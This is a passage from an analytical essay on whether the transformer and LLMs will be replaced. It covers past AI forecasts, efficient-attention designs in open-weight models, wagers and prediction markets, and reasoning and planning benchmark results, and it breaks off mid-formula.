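Recurrent networks had only just become the standard method of machine translation when the transformer outscored them in 2017. Google had switched its translation service to a recurrent network in late 2016. The usual measure of quality was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human translator's. On a standard English-to-German test, Google's best recurrent system scored 26.3, and a group of convolutional networks published by Facebook in May 2017 scored 26.4. In June, Vaswani and colleagues reported 28.4 for the transformer, with less than a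 third as much training computation as either of the other systems.

Transformers also spread fast. By 2018, most entrants in the field's annual translation contest were using them. That year, OpenAI built the first GPT model and Google built BERT, a widely used transformer for analysing text. Products changed more slowly than research. In 2020, Google's translation service used a transformer to process the original sentence but still used a recurrent network to produce the translation, because the recurrent network ran faster.

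The transformer's gain of two BLEU points was little indication of how important it would become. Its larger advantage, parallel training, only became obvious once developers had built much bigger models. Brooks came closest to a forecast when he wrote, six months after the transformer was published, that the papers behind the next big thing already existed. Three years after that, he dismissed GPT-3, which is a transformer, so knowing that a successor had been published did not help him recognise it.

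These cases make it harder to dismiss LeCun. Someone who checked the ImageNet results in 2011 would have seen no sign that a new method was about to take over, so the lack of a system that beats LLMs in 2026 is only weak evidence that none will by 2030. In each case, the successor won on a test that the older method's supporters used. A similar sign for LLMs would be a new kind of system that writes code or answers questions better than the leading LLMs, or as well for much less money. V-JEPA 2's success at moving cups doesn't qualify, since that was never the main use of LLMs.

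Both replacements also kept much of what came before. The transformer, for example, is still a neural network trained by back-propagation, so the change in 2017 made an older architecture obsolete but did not end deep learning.

### Forecasts of early human-level AI

Forecasters who expected the methods of their day to reach human level have a poor record too. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, and the winning machine relied more on special chips that searched enormous numbers of positions than on the human-like rules of thumb that Simon and Newell studied. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but no machine in 1985 came close.

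Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the 1967 statement is more reliable evidence of what he predicted. The 1970 prediction was wrong, and so was the 1967 one if a generation is about 25 or 30 years.

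Elon Musk told The New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than the smartest person within a year or two. Tworek also thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, just after Musk's first deadline, and fell well short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so by that standard these forecasts failed. But Musk has since declared that superintelligence has arrived, and if he were right, his first forecast would have been less than two years late. The recent forecasts missed by much less than Simon's prediction for 1985, which was still not true forty years later.

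Driverless cars provide a larger sample of predictions. In March 2017 Brooks saved a list of 21 predictions about when they would arrive. By January 2021, according to Brooks, twelve of the dates had passed and none of the 21 predictions had come true. Musk had also promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020, and there were none. The technology has since arrived, at least in part. Brooks notes that Waymo, Google's sister company, now has a licence to run about 4,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco, but still relies on remote staff in situations the cars can't handle.

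### How far this record can guide a forecast

Most of these examples are famous because they went wrong. Writers quote Simon because his confidence looks foolish now, and they quote Marcus's title because ChatGPT came out soon afterwards. Cautious forecasts from the same years were mostly unrecorded or forgotten. Brooks's driverless-car list is better evidence because he saved it before anyone knew the results. Similar evidence for human-level AI comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who in 2012 gathered 95 predictions of when it would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. A date in that range is close enough to excite people, but the forecaster has usually moved on by the time it arrives.

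Musk's deadline moved by less than a year in almost four years, while LeCun's has moved back about as fast as time has passed. LeCun has either seen evidence that made him expect slower progress or is using "five years" to mean "fairly soon". Musk's steadier deadline doesn't make him the better forecaster, because a fixed deadline can still be wrong.

Predictions that something won't happen before a certain year are easier to get right, because in any given year it usually doesn't happen. Many of Brooks's correct predictions are of this kind, and his prediction that there will be no clear winner by 2036 has the same advantage. LeCun's and Amodei's predictions are harder to get right, because each requires a specific large change to happen on time.

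The biggest problem is that there are so few cases. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last when almost nothing else is known about it. If the present is a random moment in its lifetime, and it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

LeCun's first deadline, January 2030, is three and a quarter years after October 2026. Deep learning has led the field for 14 years, and a rule based only on that duration gives a 19% chance that its lead ends by the deadline. Counting from the transformer paper of June 2017 gives 26%, and counting from the release of ChatGPT gives 45%. The rule uses nothing else known about the technology, and its estimate more than doubles depending on the starting event chosen.

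## What leading models are built from, and the wagers on the transformer

Technical reports are better evidence than Gott's rule, because several developers use them to describe in detail how their models work. The reports show developers replacing the transformer piece by piece. Many recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, no longer use standard attention in most of their layers, but none of the leading ones has dropped attention altogether.

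### Why developers want to replace standard attention

A text of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion pairs of tokens, or about 5 billion once the mask hides the later token in each pair. The model scores those pairs again for every attention head (one of the parallel computations in a layer) in every layer. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, which is called quadratic growth.

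Transformers also need a lot of memory to process long texts. To produce each new token, a model uses the keys and values of all the earlier ones, which it stores in a KV cache that grows with the length of the text. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a post on Philipp Dubach's blog, puts this cache at about 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model itself takes up only 140 gigabytes.

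These demands hardly matter in a short chat. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), one of the main alternatives is faster than standard attention only above about 8,000 tokens. But reasoning models and agents often run far longer than that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that the quadratic growth in attention's computation limits how much more developers can gain from longer reasoning.

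Dubach's post cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that standard attention needs quadratic time, however it is programmed, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. A model that needs much less computation therefore has to use something other than standard attention.

### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a single table of numbers, W, that never gets bigger. In Gated DeltaNet, a widely used version, each new token changes the table like this:

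1. The network computes a key k and a value v for the token, as in standard attention.
2. It fades the whole table slightly, multiplying it by a number α between 0 and 1.
3. It looks up k in the faded table to see which value comes back.
4. It compares that value with v and writes a correction into the table, with a strength β.

In symbols,

W_new = αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ

The network reads from the table by multiplying it by a query. If k has length one and β is 1, looking up k right after the update returns exactly v. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refines the fading step. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this method fades different parts of the table at different rates, so the model can keep some information for a long time while quickly forgetting the rest.

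The work per token stays the same however long the text gets, but exact recall is weaker. If keys are lists of 128 numbers, at most 128 of them can be completely independent of one another. Beyond 128 items, writing a new one disturbs old ones, so a phone number from page 3 may be garbled by page 300. Standard attention would still have page 3's keys and values stored.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry a fixed-size summary forward. The idea comes from control engineering, where a few numbers describe the state of a machine and each new input updates them. The dimensions published in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a small Nvidia model, imply a summary of about 520,000 numbers per Mamba layer, whatever the length of the text.

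Both methods are recurrent networks of a kind, but their updates are simple enough for chips to process many tokens in parallel during training.

### Reading only part of the text

Sparse attention keeps a growing store but reads only a small part of it for each token. DeepSeek's version works in three steps:

1. The model merges each short run of tokens into one compressed entry.
2. A small, cheap component called the indexer scores the entries for relevance to the current token.
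3. The main attention reads only the entries with the highest scores, plus an uncompressed window of the most recent tokens.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the layers of the smaller V4 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 21 layers, attention reads the top 512 entries. Another 20 layers read everything, but from a store compressed 128 to 1, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries.

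The indexer may fail to select the sentence that matters. That sentence remains in the store, though, so the indexer may select it for the next token, whereas information overwritten in a fixed-size memory can't be recovered.

DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much storage as its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a September model, puts the main store at 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in the company's first model. At that rate, a million tokens take less than one gigabyte, compared with 389 gigabytes in the first model. Lengthening the text from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per token by only a quarter. These are DeepSeek's own figures, but others can check them because the company has published the weights.

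### Hybrids and text diffusion

Hybrid models combine both kinds of memory, and their few standard attention layers let them look up exact details. If one layer in four keeps standard attention, the store and the number of pairs both shrink to about a quarter, but the number of pairs still grows quadratically with the length of the text. Some developers replace those few layers with sliding-window attention, which reads only the last few thousand tokens. This keeps the memory at a constant size, but the model can no longer look up exact details across the whole text.

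The cleanest test of hybrids comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. In March 2026 it released a seven-billion-parameter hybrid that, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, is almost identical to its earlier Olmo 3 model except for the architecture. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports that hybrids match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. But *Olmo Hybrid*, the accompanying paper, says there is no consensus on whether the benefits justify the risk and effort of building much larger hybrids. A laboratory about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to prefer a design it already understands.

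Text diffusion changes the order in which a model writes. The model starts with a block of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats this for the remaining blanks. Filling several blanks per step makes it fast, but words chosen in the same step can clash. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model may pick "New" and "Angeles". Filling fewer blanks per step avoids such errors but is slower. The network is usually a transformer, so text diffusion could replace next-token prediction without replacing the transformer.

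### What the open models use

The table shows the main design choices in some large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. The details on Qwen and Kimi come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), which studied the internals of several hybrids. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes Nvidia's largest model, which scales up the design of the smaller Nemotron 3 Super.

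| Model | Total parameters | How most layers combine tokens | Where standard attention remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Compressed attention, partly sparse | Replaced by compressed versions |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | Compressed sparse attention with sliding windows | Replaced by compressed versions |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Up to 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | Every fourth layer |
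| Kimi Linear (2025) | 48 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | A minority of layers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | Mamba | Some layers |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 675 billion | Attention to all earlier tokens | Every layer |

DeepSeek kept attention but greatly reduced the computation it needs, while Qwen, Kimi and Nvidia replaced most of their attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory. Mistral, a French company, kept attention to the whole text in every layer.

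DeepSeek has changed a lot more than attention. V4.1-Flash has new connections between layers and a large look-up memory, and most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the network. DeepSeek still describes the model as a transformer, and reports that post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation", only better data and more of it. DeepSeek is using architecture mainly to make the model cheaper to run, and relying on data and scale for much of the gain in ability.

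OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the architectures of their leading models. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", but OpenAI chose that name in 2018, so it isn't evidence about GPT-6 Astra's layers. DeepSeek estimated that its open model V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, so open models show what works close to the frontier. A closed laboratory could still have already moved to something quite different.

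All the models in the table still learn by predicting tokens, so dropping standard attention entirely would not bring LeCun's forecast any closer to coming true.

### What a change of architecture has been worth

Researchers measure an improvement in method by how much computation it saves. A new design that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

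Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated such savings in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each year's methods get better performance from the same parameters and data. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a total reduction by a factor of about 22,000, though they never directly observed a gain that large. They estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

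Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead ran experiments in which they took a small modern transformer and removed improvements made since 2017, such as better activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most of these had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so their combined effect was much smaller than the product of the separate factors.

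They then trained LSTMs, the older recurrent networks, and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

A growing gap like this appears when two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for the old design and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, where C is computation. The saving at equal loss is then

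saving = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

where C is now the old design's computation. If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, a thousand times more computation makes the new design's advantage about four times larger. If a and b are equal, the advantage stays the same at every scale, which is close to what Ho and colleagues' formula assumes. That helps explain why their figure for the transformer is so much lower.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out with Chinchilla contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements Gundlach's team counted contributed only 2.6. The product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the transformer accounts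 for 72% of the total.

Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla, and a small error in an exponent becomes a very large one when extrapolated that far. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, the two big changes still explained most of the total. But people have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. Their study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

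If this result is even roughly right, Amodei's argument that architecture matters little is harder to defend, because a design whose advantage grows with scale matters more as developers spend more. The result also weakens the argument that progress comes mostly from small steps, at least for pre-training, since one large step outweighed all the small ones measured.

It also suggests that the next big architecture could be hard to recognise. A design that cuts compute by a factor of two in a university's experiments might cut it by a factor of fifty at the scale of a leading laboratory, or the reverse. Some designs might even look worse than the transformer until someone trains them with enough compute. Ai2's comparison at seven billion parameters is therefore useful, but it can't show how much hybrids would help at a hundred times that size.

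### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two researchers have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks when 2027 begins. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that it would, against Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face.

Rush explained his side in October 2022, in Potts' *Podcast episode* (2022). He had become interested in S4, a state-space model that came before Mamba, and wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that their core had not changed in any important way. A programmer could still use code from 2017 with few changes.

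But he already expected to lose. Very large training runs take years to plan, which makes developers conservative. Chip makers then design hardware around whatever developers use, so each success makes the transformer harder to displace. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

He was right about the conservatism, but the core has changed more than he expected. Code from 2017 would be little use for running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because the model has an indexer and a compressed store. These changes don't help Rush's side of the wager much, since they came gradually and the models still use attention.

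The wager doesn't define "Transformer-like", and hybrids are the hardest case. A commenter on *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money Manifold market on the bet, asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, and he reportedly answered that they count as transformers if each expert is one. Another commenter asks about Jamba, a hybrid, but nobody on the page rules on it. When Potts asked about diffusion, Rush said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

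On the published evidence, Frankle should win. DeepSeek describes its models as transformers, and even the hybrids in the table rely on attention for exact recall. But if closed models have the top scores on 1 January, the two bettors may have to settle without knowing the winning model's architecture.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasting sites have several related questions. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) is almost the same as the wager. The AI researcher Leo Gao set an earlier deadline in Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, where "SOTA" means state of the art. Two other Manifold questions, *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* and *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before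 2028?*, extend a year further. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has no fixed date.

The table gives the probability that the transformer comes out ahead in each case.

| Question | Earlier probability | Latest probability | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wager, on Manifold | 56% (17 August 2025) | 64% (19 April 2026) | 129 |
| The same question on Metaculus | 72% (20 October 2024) | 98% (22 November 2025) | 19 |
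| Still the state of the art by 2026 | 68% (15 December 2024) | 97% (14 December 2025) | 70 |
| Best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 | | 63% (29 October 2025) | 10 |
| Still dominant in deep learning until 2028 | | 85% (19 April 2026) | 6 |
| First AGI is a transformer | 51% (1 February 2026) | 44% (23 February 2026) | Not shown |

Gao's question closed on 2 January 2026. By his rules, the answer is yes if the best language model is still recognisable as a transformer with modifications, and no only if it differs from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. Close calls count as yes. No publicly known leading model differed that much by then, so the rules point clearly to yes.

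The gap between Manifold's 64% and Metaculus's 98% is odd because the two questions are nearly the same. Five months separate the figures, and hybrids spread in that time. But anyone as confident as the Metaculus forecasters could have bought "yes" on Manifold in April and expected a return of over 50% by January. Play money gives traders less reason to correct a wrong price, and some may have worried about how the judges would treat a hybrid. One trader who had bet against the transformer gave up the position because they expected researchers to lose interest in new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

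The questions about the end of 2027 have too few participants to deserve much weight.

The AGI market is void if AGI hasn't arrived by 2049, so its 44% covers more than two decades in which another architecture could replace the transformer. Traders could therefore settle on that figure without expecting the transformer to disappear soon. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 should put the transformer's chances much higher, since a new architecture would have very little time to be discovered, scaled up and trained.

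This market also has the most detailed rule for hybrids. A hybrid counts as a transformer only if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters used to combine tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrent and state-space layers don't, so Nemotron's Mamba layers wouldn't. Qwen3.5 is harder to classify. Most researchers call its Gated DeltaNet layers linear attention, while Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes the same kind of layer as a linear recurrent network, and both names fit the mathematics. If the classification is unclear, the market resolves according to what the developers call their model.

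## Reasoning, planning and search: did they need a new architecture?

Until late 2024, critics had good evidence that LLMs couldn't reason or plan reliably, and several concluded that those abilities would require a different kind of system. LLMs can now do much of what the critics tested. In one important case, the developers published both the architecture and the training method, so this is the best test so far of whether a missing ability needs a new architecture.

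### What critics said before late 2024

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning tests and, in an edition that covered GPT-4, concluded that LLMs were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". In February 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University had built the tests, and his colleagues argued that LLMs can neither plan nor check their own plans. They proposed having LLMs suggest plans and a separate program check them. A month later LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that LLM reasoning was very primitive, because a model spends the same amount of computation on every token.

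Chollet's evidence was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he published in 2019. In each one, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In mid-2024 GPT-4o still solved only about 5% of them. In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

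*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reviewed two years of results on Blocksworld, a task that involves rearranging stacks of blocks into a given pattern, one block at a time. On 600 easy problems with three to five blocks, the best ordinary LLM got 62.6% right. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and relations, no LLM got even 5% right. They took this as a sign of "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models adapted text they had seen instead of working out a plan.

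These were real failures by the LLMs of the time, but the critics were guessing when they inferred from them what the architecture could ever do.

### Why it helps to write out the steps

LeCun was right that a transformer does a fixed amount of work per token. For example, a model might be given five labelled cups in a row and a long list of swaps. If it must name the final arrangement at once, it has to follow every swap within its fixed number of layers, and it will fail if the list is long enough. If it can write down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to do one swap at a time.

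Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Earlier proofs had placed transformers that answer immediately in a class of problems called TC⁰, which covers what a circuit of fixed depth can compute. Following the cups through a list of any length falls outside that class, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. For an input of n tokens, the benefit depends on how many intermediate steps the model may write:

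- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains very little.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a manageable problem.

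More generally, a transformer that writes t steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a summary of the field, adds that with no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

The proofs use an idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist. Training might never produce those weights, and the number of steps could be far too large to be practical. Still, LeCun's observation about a single token doesn't imply a limit on what a model can work out over a whole answer.

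Researchers had known since 2022 that asking an LLM to "think step by step" improved its answers. But the steps were often bad, and a mistake in one spoiled every step after it. Models had to learn to write useful steps and to detect mistakes in them.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best documented case. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers began with an existing pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked examples to copy. Training repeated this procedure:

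1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer last.
3. A simple program checks each final answer, or runs the code against test cases. It also checks that the attempt follows the required layout, but it ignores the quality of the reasoning.
4. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the average for the group:

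   advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

5. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one update.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 follow the layout. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that gets at least an occasional answer right.

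DeepSeek ran 10,400 such updates with 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward gave no credit for length. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

This training produced the rise described in the first section, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition called AIME 2024. When the model answered each question 16 times and the testers took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Some accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the single-answer score as 71.0% rather than 77.9%. That paper relied on the first version of DeepSeek's report.

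The architecture stayed the same throughout, so training accounts for the whole gain. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study, describes the finished R1 as having the same 671 billion parameters as V3 in the same mixture-of-experts design, with about 37 billion used for each token.

That answer surprised some of the critics. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, Valmeekam and colleagues assumed it had a "new (unknown) architecture" and was "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier LLMs. OpenAI has never published o1's design, so they may have been right about that model. But four months after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek reported similar results from a transformer it already had.

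### Planning tests since then

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the 600 easy Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It still solved 37.3% when the names were completely random, a test on which earlier models had scored zero.

o1-preview was much weaker on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 that needed at least 20 moves. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved each ordinary problem in about a quarter of a second at practically no cost, while o1-preview cost $42 per hundred problems.

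Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the test far harder in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised version, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The models couldn't use tools, and a validation program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave leading conventional planners 30 minutes per task.

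| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner (Scorpion Maidu) | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1's score matters most here because its architecture is public. It is a transformer, and it solved 157 tasks that critics in 2024 would have expected it to fail. The companies behind the two higher-scoring models don't publish their architectures.

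Gemini's reasoning showed some sign of recall. It recognised the disguised puzzle in four of the eight domains, for example by noticing that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban, a well-known computer game. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks with the disguised names than with the ordinary ones, so recall can't explain most of the result.

The models still plan unevenly across domains. Gemini solved 16 of the 45 tasks in Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, where the three planners solved between 28 and 34. Conventional planners also keep a clear lead at finding the shortest plan. Formal planning tasks supply every rule in advance, but people usually have to plan without knowing every rule. LeCun means something broader by planning, since his planner has to predict what each action will do from its own world model.

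### From puzzles to games without instructions

The ARC benchmarks come closer to that, because the solver has to discover the rules. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best models scored about 3% on it in May 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. The best score in September was about 95%.

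Reasoning models already existed when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3%. The best score has since risen by 90 points, and no laboratory has announced another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Undisclosed changes in architecture could have contributed, but researchers using open models made a similar jump. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without an internet connection, according to a press release from her team (FinanzNachrichten, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*).

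ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games that have no instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it the screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while a provider adapter adds the developer's memory features.

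| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December results | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December results | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December results | 81.2% | – |

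The December figures come from Faisal. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be comparable. OpenAI said the score had tripled, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the company probably used a different set of games.

### The model and the software around it

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point gap between its best scores in the two came from the surrounding software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Being able to keep earlier work, which the adapter allowed, helped Astra more than reasoning harder did.

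One oddity in the standard results fits this explanation. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" but only 17.5% at "low". Without hidden reasoning, a model may put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness preserves, but nobody has tested this.

Designers can also, in effect, cheat by building their own knowledge of the games into a harness. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's features, by contrast, contain no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepts settings of that kind if they are available to every customer and the developer reports the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

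The model mattered too, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same features and still scored far below Astra. A score near 100% therefore measures a model together with its software, which is what matters to someone deciding whether LLMs can do a job. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models.

How far the skill extends is less certain. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games that developers can't train for directly. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games.

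### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known case against reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

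Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. On puzzles beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they hadn't reached their token limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't learned to reason in a general way.

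Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with help from Claude and partly as a joke, but it made two serious points. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models were marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. And a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes at least 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to list. When he asked for a program that would print the moves instead, models wrote a correct one.

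His second reply is weaker than the first. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, which should fit easily into the space available, yet the models were already failing at that size. Many textbooks also include a program for the Tower of Hanoi, so writing one takes little reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of passengers when a solution existed, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve it a few moves at a time.

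Apple's team had therefore found a real weakness in how models carry out long procedures, though one of its four puzzles was partly faulty. The weakness doesn't appear to be a fixed limit. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, produced a valid 1,729-step plan in a domain about scheduling lifts. Each step is simpler than a move in a large tower puzzle, but one wrong step would have made the whole plan invalid. Under LeCun's compounding-error argument, such a result would be very unlikely.

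### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Another objection is that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

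1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

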